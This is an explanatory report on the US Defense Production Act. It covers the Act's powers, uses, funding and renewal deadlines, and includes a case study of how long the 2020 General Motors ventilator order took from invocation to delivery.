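# The Defense Production Act: what it has been used for and how fast it delivered

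## What the Defense Production Act is

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a United States law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense. Under it, the government can require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, pay firms to expand production, and bring competitors together to plan, giving them a defense against antitrust claims. Congress wrote the Act for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for missiles, hurricane repairs, ventilators, infant formula and natural gas. Most of its provisions expire unless Congress renews them, and in December 2026 they were in effect under a ten-week extension.

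### Origin and titles

During the Second World War, the First and Second War Powers Acts gave the executive branch wide control over industry. The second, from 1942, let the armed services place contracts that took priority over all private business, and let the president allocate scarce materials. Most of this authority lapsed after 1945, but the Truman administration wanted much of it back when war broke out in Korea in June 1950. According to Neenan and Nicastro's (2023) history for the Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Truman told Congress that the country urgently needed more manpower, supplies and equipment, and asked for help with the strain that rearmament would put on the civilian economy. The Act became law on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the war began.

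That double worry, about weapons and about the home economy, explains how much the first version covered. It had seven titles:

- Title I: priorities and allocations
- Title II: requisitioning of property
- Title III: expansion of productive capacity
- Title IV: price and wage controls
- Title V: labor disputes
- Title VI: consumer and real estate credit
- Title VII: general provisions

Congress let Titles IV and V expire on April 30, 1953, and Titles II and VI on June 30 of that year, though the expired text stayed in the statute until 2009. Titles I, III and VII remain. The 1950 bill went to the banking committees because it dealt so heavily with prices and credit, and their successors (House Financial Services and Senate Banking) still oversee the Act.

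Title I lets the government place "rated orders", which are contracts or purchase orders that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of unrated ones. It also contains the rarer power of allocation, which lets the government control how scarce materials, services or facilities are distributed. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, equipment for factories, and purchases. These include purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy future output so that a firm will build the capacity to make it. Most of the money for Title III comes from the Defense Production Act Fund, a Treasury account managed by the secretary of defense. Title VII contains the act's definitions and expiry date. It also lets the president demand information from companies and approve voluntary agreements among competing firms.

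The loss of Title II matters for speed because requisitioning let the government take goods that already existed. A rated order puts the government ahead of other customers for goods that a firm still has to make or ship, and Title III money often goes to capacity that hasn't been built yet. Allocation is the closest substitute because it can redirect existing supplies, but the government has seldom used it in recent decades.

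### What counts as national defense

Every major power in the Act depends on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has broadened several times. The 1950 definition was already fairly broad but focused on military work. It covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense."

The Energy Security Act of 1980 designated energy a "strategic and critical material" for the Act's purposes, and the current definition of "national defense" begins with programs for "military and energy production or construction." Congress added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, in 1994, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The latest change, in 2009, added homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure.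 The definition also covers stockpiling and space.

The act's definition of national defense does not mention public health, but it includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. That covers measures to limit a hazard's effects on civilians, and a pandemic can reasonably be treated as such a hazard. A 2012 executive order put the secretary of health and human services in charge of Title I powers over health resources. Another, on March 18, 2020, delegated Title I authority over the medical resources needed against COVID-19. In December 2023, President Biden allowed the Department of Health and Human Services to use Title III for essential medicines.

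*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the Act as a wartime law that presidents of both parties now use to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." The statutory history supports the claim that the definition has expanded. Whether the newer uses are good policy is a separate question with little bearing on how fast products are delivered. Because a very wide range of products can qualify, a reader can infer almost nothing about how soon a product will arrive from the fact that the Act applies to it.

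### Uses and money

Use of the Act has risen and fallen since 1950. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes frequent use from 1950 to 1953 and then a long decline, with Title III apparently not invoked from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Outside the military, the government used Title I to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts in 2001, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the hurricanes of 2017. The government used Title I at least 73 times for COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. In 2022 the Biden administration used the Act for infant formula, for munitions and materials after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and for clean energy. President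 Trump invoked Title III for domestic minerals in March 2025 and for a series of energy projects in April 2026. A memorandum on munitions followed on June 11, 2026. The finding quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* matches the Act's language on voluntary agreements, a Title VII power. By October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), money under the Act was going to a pipeline meant to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

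Counts of DPA invocations do not all measure the same thing. An "invocation" can be a presidential memorandum covering a whole industry or a purchase order for one generator. Five hundred orders in a hurricane season may involve less industrial effort than a single Title III project. A news report that a president "invoked the DPA" does not specify which power the president used or whether any company has a contract.

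The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal 2020. Most of that is the $10 billion for the pandemic in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. The CARES Act of 2020 and the 2025 budget reconciliation law each supplied $1 billion, a 2022 Ukraine supplemental $600 million, and the Inflation Reduction Act $500 million. Those five laws alone add up to $13.1 billion, so the total is higher once annual defense appropriations are included. Levin, speaking before the reconciliation law passed, put appropriations to the Fund from fiscal 2020 through 2025 at no less than $4.4 billion, excluding the $10 billion for the pandemic. Adding that $10 billion and the reconciliation law's $1 billion brings the total to roughly $15.4 billion. In the ten fiscal years before 2020, the Fund had received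 about $952 million.

The Defense Department has requested approximately $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027 alone, more than twice the $13.1 billion. The largest items that the Congressional Research Service lists are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress would have to appropriate the money before officials could commit it to contracts. Current law also caps the Fund's uncommitted balance at $750 million at the end of each fiscal year, so officials would have to commit nearly all of any such sum placed in the Fund within the year, unless Congress raised or waived the cap.

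### Expiry and renewal

The Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times, sometimes late. The Act lapsed on October 20, 1990, and Congress did not renew it until August 17, 1991, after the Gulf War had ended. The new law backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The Act lapsed a second time from October to November 2025.

Congress used to renew the Defense Production Act for years at a time, and the 2018 renewal ran for six, to September 30, 2025. The extensions since then have been short. The first ran to January 30, 2026, and the second, in the annual defense authorization act, ran to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The third runs to December 11, 2026, under section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which amends section 717(a) of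 the Defense Production Act (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The funding law passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), and the president signed it on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

The expiry date was still December 11 on December 8, when the texts of two bills that could carry another extension appeared. One is a further stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would fund agencies through March 19, 2027. The new funding date would not by itself extend the DPA, because the September law wrote December 11 directly into the Act, so a renewal would need its own clause. The other is the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for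 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Neither bill was law on December 8. The current expiry date is in section 717(a), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4564(a), as most recently amended.

If the Act lapsed, the government would lose Title III and its ordinary power to issue rated orders under the Act. Four sections have no expiry date and would remain in force, including those that cover voluntary agreements, shield companies from liability when they comply with government orders, and provide the basis for the committee that reviews foreign investment. The military would also keep some narrower priority powers under other statutes, including the Selective Service Act of 1948. It is hard to say how much short extensions discourage companies, but a firm considering a new plant on the strength of a federal purchase commitment has some reason to care whether the program will still exist in a few months.

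Section 102 of the September stopgap also bars the Defense Department from using the stopgap funds to start producing items that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or to raise production rates above the level that fiscal 2026 funds sustained. An end to these limits did not look close in early December. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced full-year funding only for the legislative branch and for military construction and veterans affairs, not for the main defense appropriations bill, which normally contains annual DPA money.

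### The proposed rewrite

The proposed DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would provide a longer renewal, extending the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, 2026, but no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August. In June, a draft amendment to the defense authorization bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeated some of H.R. 7688's wording, which suggests that supporters were looking for a faster way to pass the renewal.

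The change to Title I may be the most consequential. The president can currently use the priority power whenever he or she deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." H.R. 7688 would also require one of three conditions: a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. This requirement could be easy to meet, because presidents declare national emergencies freely and many stay in force for years. Without such a declaration, though, it would be a serious restriction, since the Defense Department has reported putting a priority rating in virtually all of its eligible contracts, whether or not there is an emergency. The version of the bill on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor also limits control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with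 a possible extension of up to 180 days.

On Title III the bill would take the required findings away from the president and give them to agency officials and members of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that now mostly reports on Title I. For purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, current law requires an act of Congress once the total aimed at a shortfall passes $50 million. H.R. 7688 would drop that requirement and ask only for written notice above $100 million. It would raise the cap on the Fund's uncommitted balance to $2 billion, set terms for government equity stakes in companies, and create a program for critical minerals. In the other direction, it would make loan guarantees depend on the fund manager's consent and end the president's power to waive notice to Congress for loans and guarantees in an emergency. It would also give public health events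 more weight in the definition of national defense. (It renumbers the titles too, so that Title III would become Title II and Title VII would become Title III.)

Some of these changes would probably shorten the wait for a contract, and others could lengthen it. None would do much to shorten the time a supplier needs after getting the contract, which can be most of the wait. In April 2026 the president determined that natural gas transmission capacity was essential to national defense. Six months later, money was going to a pipeline project. The question for a New York household hoping to burn that gas, as for every use of the Act, is how long after the order is signed the goods will arrive.

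## How an invocation becomes an order or a contract

Delivery first waits on paperwork, which depends on the power the president has used. The section number in the president's document is the surest way to identify that power. Section 101 is the Title I power to rank orders and allocate supplies. Under Title III, sections 301 and 302 cover loan guarantees and loans, and section 303 covers purchases and subsidies. Section 705 covers demands for information, and section 708 voluntary agreements. The word "determination" in a title does not identify the power, since presidents sign determinations under both Title I and Title III. The energy determinations of April 2026 cited section 303, so they allowed federal spending but did not require any company to act. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on July 30, led within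 a month to a ban on exporting certain kinds of scrap.

When a news report doesn't say which title applies, what the company gets or has to do can suggest the answer. Funding suggests Title III, because a priority rating under Title I brings a supplier only the price of the goods. Roll Call's description of October's pipeline funding as a "cash infusion" was therefore enough to make Title I unlikely. A duty to fill one customer's order first suggests Title I, and a meeting of competitors suggests Title VII.

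Some spending that people associate with the Act did not use it. Between March 2020 and September 2021, the Defense Department reported 60 projects to expand American production of medical supplies. Only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The other 54, worth about $2.9 billion, had similar aims but ran under other authorities.

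### Title I: rated orders

A rated order is an ordinary purchase with a priority rating attached. Under the 2012 executive order that delegates these powers, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first find in writing that the program behind the purchase promotes national defense. The same executive order divides responsibility for goods among departments: Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Commerce has most of the rest. Agencies mostly use Commerce's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700), and the other departments modeled their own rules on these.

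To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must make two further findings: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on Title I in general, but section 101(b) of the Act requires them only for controls on general civilian distribution. The Pentagon could hardly place rated orders by the hundred thousand if each one needed them. Orders meant to maximize domestic energy supplies need a separate pair of findings under section 101(c).

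A purchase order becomes a rated order when it includes a rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the wording of the statement. In a typical rating, such as DO-A3 or DX-A2, the letters before the hyphen give the priority level and the symbol after it identifies the program (A2 means missiles and space). DO orders go ahead of all unrated orders. DX orders go ahead of both DO and unrated orders, and only a few programs get them.

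The rating matters only when a supplier cannot meet all its delivery dates. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a month and has ten months of orders waiting. A rated order for 100 pumps, due next month, goes to the front of the queue, and the customers behind it wait a month longer. The government gets its pumps about ten months sooner than it would without the rating, but the factory's output does not rise. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order on how the department uses ratings, confirms that a supplier must comply even when this hurts unrated customers who ordered earlier.

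The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives suppliers 15 working days (three weeks) to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Suppliers must explain any rejection in writing. The Agriculture Department's rule for food, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), sets the same deadlines. An order for emergency preparedness can set a shorter deadline if it includes an extra statement.

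A supplier that can't meet the requested delivery date must offer the earliest date it can meet. It may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its terms of sale or payment, or if it does not normally sell the item, according to SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chip manufacturer's guide to the rules. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in those two years, whichever is greater, according to the text of the rules published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A supplier can also refuse an order from a private buyer who makes the item itself, or one that would violate another Commerce order under the Act.

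The exception for items a firm does not normally sell most limits what Title I can achieve. It lets a furniture maker turn down a rated order for body armor. The government can get around this because the Act covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work, and Neenan and Nicastro note that the department in charge can override the grounds for refusal. But an override would not give the furniture maker looms, ballistic fiber or people who know how to test a vest, so in practice the power works best on goods a firm already makes.

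Contractors also pass ratings down the supply chain. A missile maker with a DO-A2 order puts DO-A2 on its order for motor casings, the casing maker puts it on its order for steel, and each order must carry all four elements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), a rule from the Commerce office that runs the system, lets firms leave the rating off orders below $125,000, which was half the government's threshold for simplified purchasing at the time. The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* page shows that the rules changed again in July 2026, so a supplier should check the current text before relying on a figure.

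Each tier of suppliers has its own deadline to reply. If three tiers each took the full 15 working days and only then ordered from the next, the last would accept nine weeks after the first order. Most firms presumably answer sooner. Ratings also have no legal force outside the United States. For foreign parts, the Pentagon relies on security-of-supply arrangements with other governments, and the 2024 rule added nine countries to the published list, including Japan, South Korea and Israel.

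When two rated orders of the same level conflict, or a supplier is late, the buyer can file a form asking for "special priorities assistance". Officials then decide which order goes first or find another source.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable under section 103 of the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 707 protects a company that obeys from liability for doing so, for example when it delivers late to an unrated customer, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Neenan and Nicastro note, citing the 1996 Supreme Court case *Hercules v. United States*, that a company that makes a harmful product under a rated contract can still face claims from the people it injures, and the government does not automatically cover the cost.

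Hardly any rated orders reach the news. The Pentagon places an average of 300,000 a year, or roughly 1,200 every working day, according to Nicastro (2024), *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro*, testimony to a House subcommittee. The Department of Homeland Security placed 120 in 2022. Agencies placed 73 ratings for COVID-19 in a year and a half, a number the Pentagon would reach in about half an hour at its average pace. These counts are an imperfect comparison because the orders differ so much in size. Still, the Act is typically used to place a routine order for something a firm already makes, and the firm has filled such orders before. Announced uses are unusual, and there is no reason to expect them to run as smoothly.

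### Title I: allocation

FEMA used the allocation power during the COVID-19 pandemic to allocate scarce medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nicastro, citing the Defense Department, overlooked this use when reporting in 2024 that the government had not invoked the power since 1974. The power also remains the basis of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis.

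The July 2026 determination shows the steps clearly. In it, President Trump made both findings in section 101(b) for "recoverable" critical minerals, meaning scrap and waste that contain them, and directed the secretary of commerce to act and to publish the document. *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Commerce published a rule on August 6, a week after the determination, and that it took effect on August 27. Since then, American sellers of tungsten scrap and of "black mass" (shredded lithium-ion batteries) have had to make all their monthly sales to US buyers unless Commerce grants an exception. The rule lasts a year, and Commerce can extend it.

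The binding rule came quickly, four weeks after the president's signature, but it was narrower than the determination, which also covered rare-earth magnets and the metal shavings known as swarf. The rule controls only who may buy the scrap. It doesn't require anyone to build a refinery, and one listed ground for an exception is a plan to send scrap abroad for processing and bring the refined material back. Commerce aims to answer exception requests within 14 days. The rule could keep scrap in the country immediately, but how soon that scrap becomes usable metal depends on whether there are refineries to process it.

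### Title III: loans, purchases and promises to buy

Title III lets agencies finance the building of production capacity. Under section 301, an agency can guarantee a private loan, promising to repay the lender if the borrower defaults. Under section 302, it can lend directly. Both require money that Congress has specifically provided for the purpose. Except in a declared national emergency, the president, or an agency head acting for the president, must also find that credit is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need and that the borrower will probably repay.

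Section 303 is the more flexible tool, covering purchases, subsidies, factory equipment and purchase commitments. A purchase commitment helps a firm that could build a plant but doubts it will have customers when the plant opens. The firm can use the government's promise to plan, and perhaps to borrow, but it can't deliver the goods until the plant is built. In July 2025 the Pentagon also agreed to buy $400 million of stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials under section 303, which does not explicitly mention equity.

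Before the government can spend money under section 303, the president must sign a determination that the item is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without government action, and that the proposed help is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. The president cannot delegate this, but one determination can serve for years and cover many projects. In January 2024 the Pentagon had determinations or waivers in force for nineteen areas of industry. A company can therefore win an award without a new White House announcement, so the date of the determination may be a poor guide to how long that company waited.

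The president must also notify Congress of the shortfall before spending to fix it. Once the total passes $50 million, actions under section 303 require both 30 days' written notice and an act of Congress, while loans and guarantees require only notice. The president can waive the $50 million threshold, along with the findings, in a declared national emergency or to avert a shortfall that would "severely impair" national defense. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and President Trump used it in each of the April 2026 energy determinations.

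The slower part is choosing a company and agreeing on terms. The Pentagon often begins with a "broad agency announcement", an open call for ideas with no budget attached. Companies send in short white papers, and officials negotiate with those whose proposals they like. The firms must do substantially all the work in the United States or Canada or, since a change in the law for fiscal 2024, in Australia or Britain. All six companies that GAO interviewed about pandemic awards reported what they called minor trouble with white papers, contract terms or invoices. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have on their own, and three said they would not have made the investment without it. The companies had just received the money, so they had reason to speak well of it.

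### Title VII: agreements and information

Title VII can help officials find out where goods are, but it does not supply goods by itself. Before competitors can plan together under section 708, an official with authority under the Act must find that a condition exists that may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparedness for it. The official then consults the industry and approves an agreement. Joining is voluntary, and firms that act within the agreement have a legal defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims, though they can still be sued.

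Setting up a new voluntary agreement takes months. FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect on August 17, 2020, five months after the first pandemic orders under the Act, and its plan for protective equipment followed on December 8. FEMA officials told GAO that they could set up another agreement more quickly after having done it once. The shipping industry avoids the delay with standing agreements that commit vessels for military use and that firms renew each year.

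Section 705 lets the government demand records, reports and sworn testimony from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Officials must first define the scope of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. Commerce uses this power mostly to survey defense suppliers. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, a small sum for a large company. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

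The table sets out what each power can do.

| Power | What it compels | What it pays for | What it only permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order (section 101) | A firm must accept the order and fill it ahead of lower-priority ones | The goods ordered, from the buyer's own budget | Nothing |
| Allocation (section 101) | Firms must follow limits on how they distribute or use materials, services or facilities | Nothing | Exceptions, on request |
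| Loan guarantees and loans (sections 301 and 302) | Nothing | Credit to create or expand capacity | Firms may apply |
| Purchases, purchase commitments, subsidies and equipment (section 303) | Nothing | Output, future output and factory equipment | Firms may bid |
| Information demand (section 705) | A firm must hand over records or testify | Nothing | Nothing |
| Voluntary agreement (section 708) | Nothing | Nothing | Competitors may coordinate, with a legal defense |

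### Infant formula in May 2022

Nicastro lists baby formula among the few cases in which the government used Title I to relieve a commercial shortage. On May 18, 2022, President Biden signed a memorandum giving the secretary of health and human services the Title I power over formula ingredients. Four days later, on May 22, the department approved the first two uses, for the manufacturers Abbott and Reckitt.

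The two approvals let the formula companies put priority ratings on orders to their own suppliers, for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup and for factory supplies such as filters. A sugar refiner that received a rated order had to fill it before its unrated orders. The approvals did not order the companies to make formula, which both already did. The intervention was small, and sensible if a lack of ingredients was limiting a factory's output.

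It is much harder to establish how much extra formula the ratings produced. The shortage had become acute after Abbott recalled products and closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in February. The plant had not closed for lack of sugar, so a rating could not reopen it. Abbott restarted production there on June 4 under an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration, but a flood stopped it again less than two weeks later. Changes in national output that summer therefore reflect both any effect of the ratings and the disruptions at one very large factory.

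Imports also make it harder to judge the effect of the Defense Production Act. The first military flight carrying formula from Europe landed in Indianapolis on May 22, the same day as the first approvals under the Act. Those flights relied on government-arranged aircraft and looser import rules for foreign brands, neither of which needed the Act. The first approvals could only help formula that Abbott and Reckitt had yet to make, though a parent who found a can of European formula in early June might well have credited the May 18 announcement.

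### Where the time goes before a contract exists

HHS could act in four days in 2022 partly because it had spent two years learning how. In early 2020 it was not ready. GAO had identified the problem in 2008, when it found that some agencies had no system or regulations for using Title I. It recommended that they write regulations and consider approving programs and rating contracts for likely emergency supplies in advance.

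Agencies were slow to write the rules that Congress ordered in September 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) took effect in September 2014, almost five years later. The Agriculture Department published its rule for food in 2015. In November 2018, the Defense Department's rule for water was still an early draft.

Rules for using the Act existed when the pandemic began, but HHS and FEMA had too few people trained to use them. HHS contracting staff had little training or experience with the Act, and the department turned to the Pentagon to handle its production contracts. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees and borrowed 26 more from around the government. Only some of the 26 knew the Act, and many needed training during the emergency. HHS was already trying to use the Act when it set up an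 office for it in June 2020 and another for expanding production in September.

Moving money between departments also caused delays. HHS had funds and the Pentagon had contracting officers, but a senior Pentagon official told Congress in June 2020 that the department had struggled to get other agencies' money transferred in time. Some of this delay should not recur, because the two departments later wrote a handbook on these transfers and the Pentagon now has a permanent office for urgent requests from other agencies. It is less certain how well HHS has retained the lessons. In 2021, HHS and the Pentagon missed their own deadline for a plan to shift the work back to HHS.

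Inexperience also led officials to put ratings on too many orders at once. Makers of ventilators and N95 masks needed meltblown fabric, a fine plastic mesh that was scarce in early 2020, and more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy it at the same time. A rating puts a buyer ahead of unrated customers but not ahead of others with the same rating, so HHS officials helped the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. Agencies then began meeting to check for such conflicts. They discussed liquid oxygen, for example, which hospitals, water treatment plants and rocket launch sites all use.

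Title III also needs an appropriation, and even after Congress provides one, years can pass before a contract is signed. In February 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced an $11.8 million award to Umicore Optical Materials for processing materials used in optics. It had made the award on January 30, with money from the 2022 Ukraine supplemental. The department blamed the delay on the government shutdown of late 2025, but that lasted about six weeks, and the money was more than three years old. Officials may have chosen the project late, so the company did not necessarily wait three years.

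The Defense Production Act Fund can't hold several billion dollars in reserve for the next pandemic or war, because any balance above its $750 million cap at the end of a fiscal year goes back to the Treasury. In a big emergency, officials therefore have to go to Congress first. Money appropriated during a fiscal year doesn't count toward the cap until the end of the following year, which gives officials enough time to place most contracts. In 2024 the Pentagon asked to raise the cap to $1 billion, which would have helped only a little.

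Staffing could limit Title III awards more than funding does. In fiscal 2023 the Pentagon committed about $683 million to 43 Title III projects, an average of $16 million each. Its fiscal 2027 request, about $30 billion, is more than 44 times that total. Officials could reduce the number of new contracts needed by making larger awards and putting some of the money into existing projects. But an office used to making a few dozen awards a year probably could not award that much both quickly and well.

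### What the Act cannot do

Some delays have causes outside the Act, which does not waive environmental reviews or building permits. A mine with a signed Title III award still has to wait for its permits unless another law shortens the process. H.R. 7688 would let the president waive or revise regulations to speed up some permits for critical minerals and technologies, which suggests that its sponsors see permitting as an obstacle.

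The Act does not supply skilled workers either. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so the government can put a shipyard's steel order first but cannot require a welder to work there. Title III money can pay for machines years before workers have learned to run them, and the bill would let agencies direct some of that money to recruiting and training. The Act also gives the government no power to set wages or prices without a vote of Congress.

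The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government seize plants or goods, because Title II has lapsed. (Truman based his 1952 seizure of the steel mills on other claimed powers, and the Supreme Court struck it down.) An owner who accepts a rated order still decides how to run the factory, as long as the order ships on time. If the factory is too small, the government can offer to help expand it, but the owner can refuse.

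## Measuring the lag: the ventilator orders of 2020

On March 27, 2020, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to build ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do. Hospitals treating COVID-19 feared they would soon run out of the machines, which breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. GM delivered the last of 30,000 ventilators five months after the order. Whether that was fast, and how much credit the Act deserves, depends on what one measures and from which date.

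### The measures

The award lag is the time from an invocation of the Act to a signed contract or rated order. The first-delivery lag runs from the invocation to the first usable goods, and the completion lag runs from the invocation to the full contracted quantity or the planned rate of production. All three can be calculated from the dates. The speed-up is how much earlier the goods arrived than they would have without the Act. It is harder to measure because it requires a guess about when they would otherwise have arrived, and it can't be inferred from the lags, since an order that took five months might have saved a year or no time at all.

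First-delivery and completion lags each describe a single day, which can mislead when a firm ships a few units early and most of them late. The quantity-weighted mean lag corrects for this. It multiplies the size of each delivery by its delay in days, adds up the results, and divides by the total quantity:

mean lag = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ Q

Here q is the number of units in a delivery, d is the number of days since the invocation, and Q is the total number of units. If a firm delivers 10 ventilators after 20 days and 90 more after 120 days, its first-delivery lag is 20 days, its completion lag is 120 days, and its mean lag is 110 days. The mean lag is much closer than the first-delivery lag to the wait most of its customers experienced.

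### The General Motors order in dates

The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* directed the secretary of health and human services to require GM to accept and prioritize contracts for however many ventilators the secretary thought appropriate. It set no quantity, price or date. HHS set those terms in a $489.4 million contract announced on April 8. Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the schedule as 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and 30,000 by the end of August. The award therefore came 12 days after the order, the first delivery deadline 66 days after it, and the final deadline about 157 days after it.

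GM and its partner Ventec Life Systems, the small company that had designed the ventilator, started shipping much sooner than that. The first machines reached two Chicago-area hospitals on April 17, as General Motors (2020) announced that day, so the actual first-delivery lag was 21 days. The 30,000th arrived on August 31, according to General Motors (2020), so the completion lag was 157 days, as planned. But the early shipments totaled only 54 ventilators, less than 0.2% of the order. Each hospital got ten, and another 34 went to an airport in Gary, Indiana, for distribution, according to Inside INdiana Business' *GM Kokomo*.

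If GM met its targets and shipped at an even pace between them, the mean lag was a little under 100 days, and the average ventilator arrived in early July. This estimate is based on planned milestones, not shipping records. GM planned to ship more than 600 machines in April and almost half the order by the end of June, as Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* reported, and 6,132 were due by June 1. Counting every machine as delivered on one of the two due dates would give a mean lag of (6,132 × 66 + 23,868 × 157) ÷ 30,000, or 138 days, which is too high because the plant shipped continuously.

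Even the award date of the GM contract is uncertain. GM says it completed the order in 154 days, a count that starts on March 30. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* gives the same date for the earliest of the ten ventilator contracts that HHS awarded that spring. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) lists the GM contract under May 4, at $476.1 million, but notes that GAO could not verify all its award dates. The award lag could therefore be 3 days if the contract was awarded on March 30, 12 days if it was awarded on April 8, when HHS announced the terms, or 38 days if it was awarded on May 4. A preliminary agreement in March followed by a final contract in May would explain the spread, but April 8 is the most practical date to use.

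The choice of start date makes a bigger difference:

| Counting from | Days to contract (April 8) | Days to first delivery (April 17) | Days to completion (August 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency declared (January 31) | 68 | 77 | 213 |
| First call between GM and Ventec (March 17) | 22 | 31 | 167 |
| Presidential memorandum (March 27) | 12 | 21 | 157 |
| Contract announced (April 8) | 0 | 9 | 145 |

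The right starting date depends on what is being judged: the memorandum for the Act, the contract for the factory, and the day officials should have seen a shortage coming for the whole government response. That last date is debatable, but January 31 is a reasonable candidate. Counting from then, the first delivery took 77 days, and 68 of them had passed before HHS announced a contract.

### What the order added

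By March 27, the day of the memorandum, GM and Ventec had been working together for ten days. A nonprofit group, Stop the Spread, arranged their first calls on March 17 and 18, and a GM team flew to Seattle the next day. GM contacted its suppliers on March 20 and within 72 hours had a plan to obtain every part. Crews began preparing the plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on March 25. On March 27, General Motors' *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators* (2020) announced that the first ventilators could ship in April and that output could pass 10,000 a month, "depending on the needs of the federal government."

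The federal government had not decided what it needed. The White House had been about to announce a deal for as many as 80,000 ventilators but backed away from the price of about $1 billion, according to a New York Times report summarized in KFF Health News' *White House Gets Cold Feet Over $1B Price Tag For Ventilators* (2020). Several hundred million dollars of that would have been due up front to retool the plant, Supply Chain Dive noted. But a person familiar with the talks told ABC News, in a report carried by Good Morning America, that officials backed away because they thought the plant would take too long to reach full production. In *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), Trump blamed the company, saying that "GM was wasting time" and that the virus was too urgent for the usual give-and-take over a contract.

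The Act arguably broke this deadlock. The deal had stalled by March 26. By March 30 officials and the companies were settling how many ventilators the government would buy, and on March 31 Ventec's chief strategy officer, Chris Brooks, said the company had a "commitment" from the government. Ventec's chief executive, Chris Kiple, told the Associated Press, in a story published by Fortune (2020), that Ventec needed federal money to pay suppliers and to raise its own output from 200 ventilators a month to 1,000 or more. Even at 1,000 a month, Ventec alone would have needed two and a half years to make 30,000. The rating also let GM's orders for parts go ahead of unrated ones. In The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract*, Alex Azar, the health secretary, gave this as a reason for using it, along with the need to send the machines through the national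 stockpile to wherever they were needed most.

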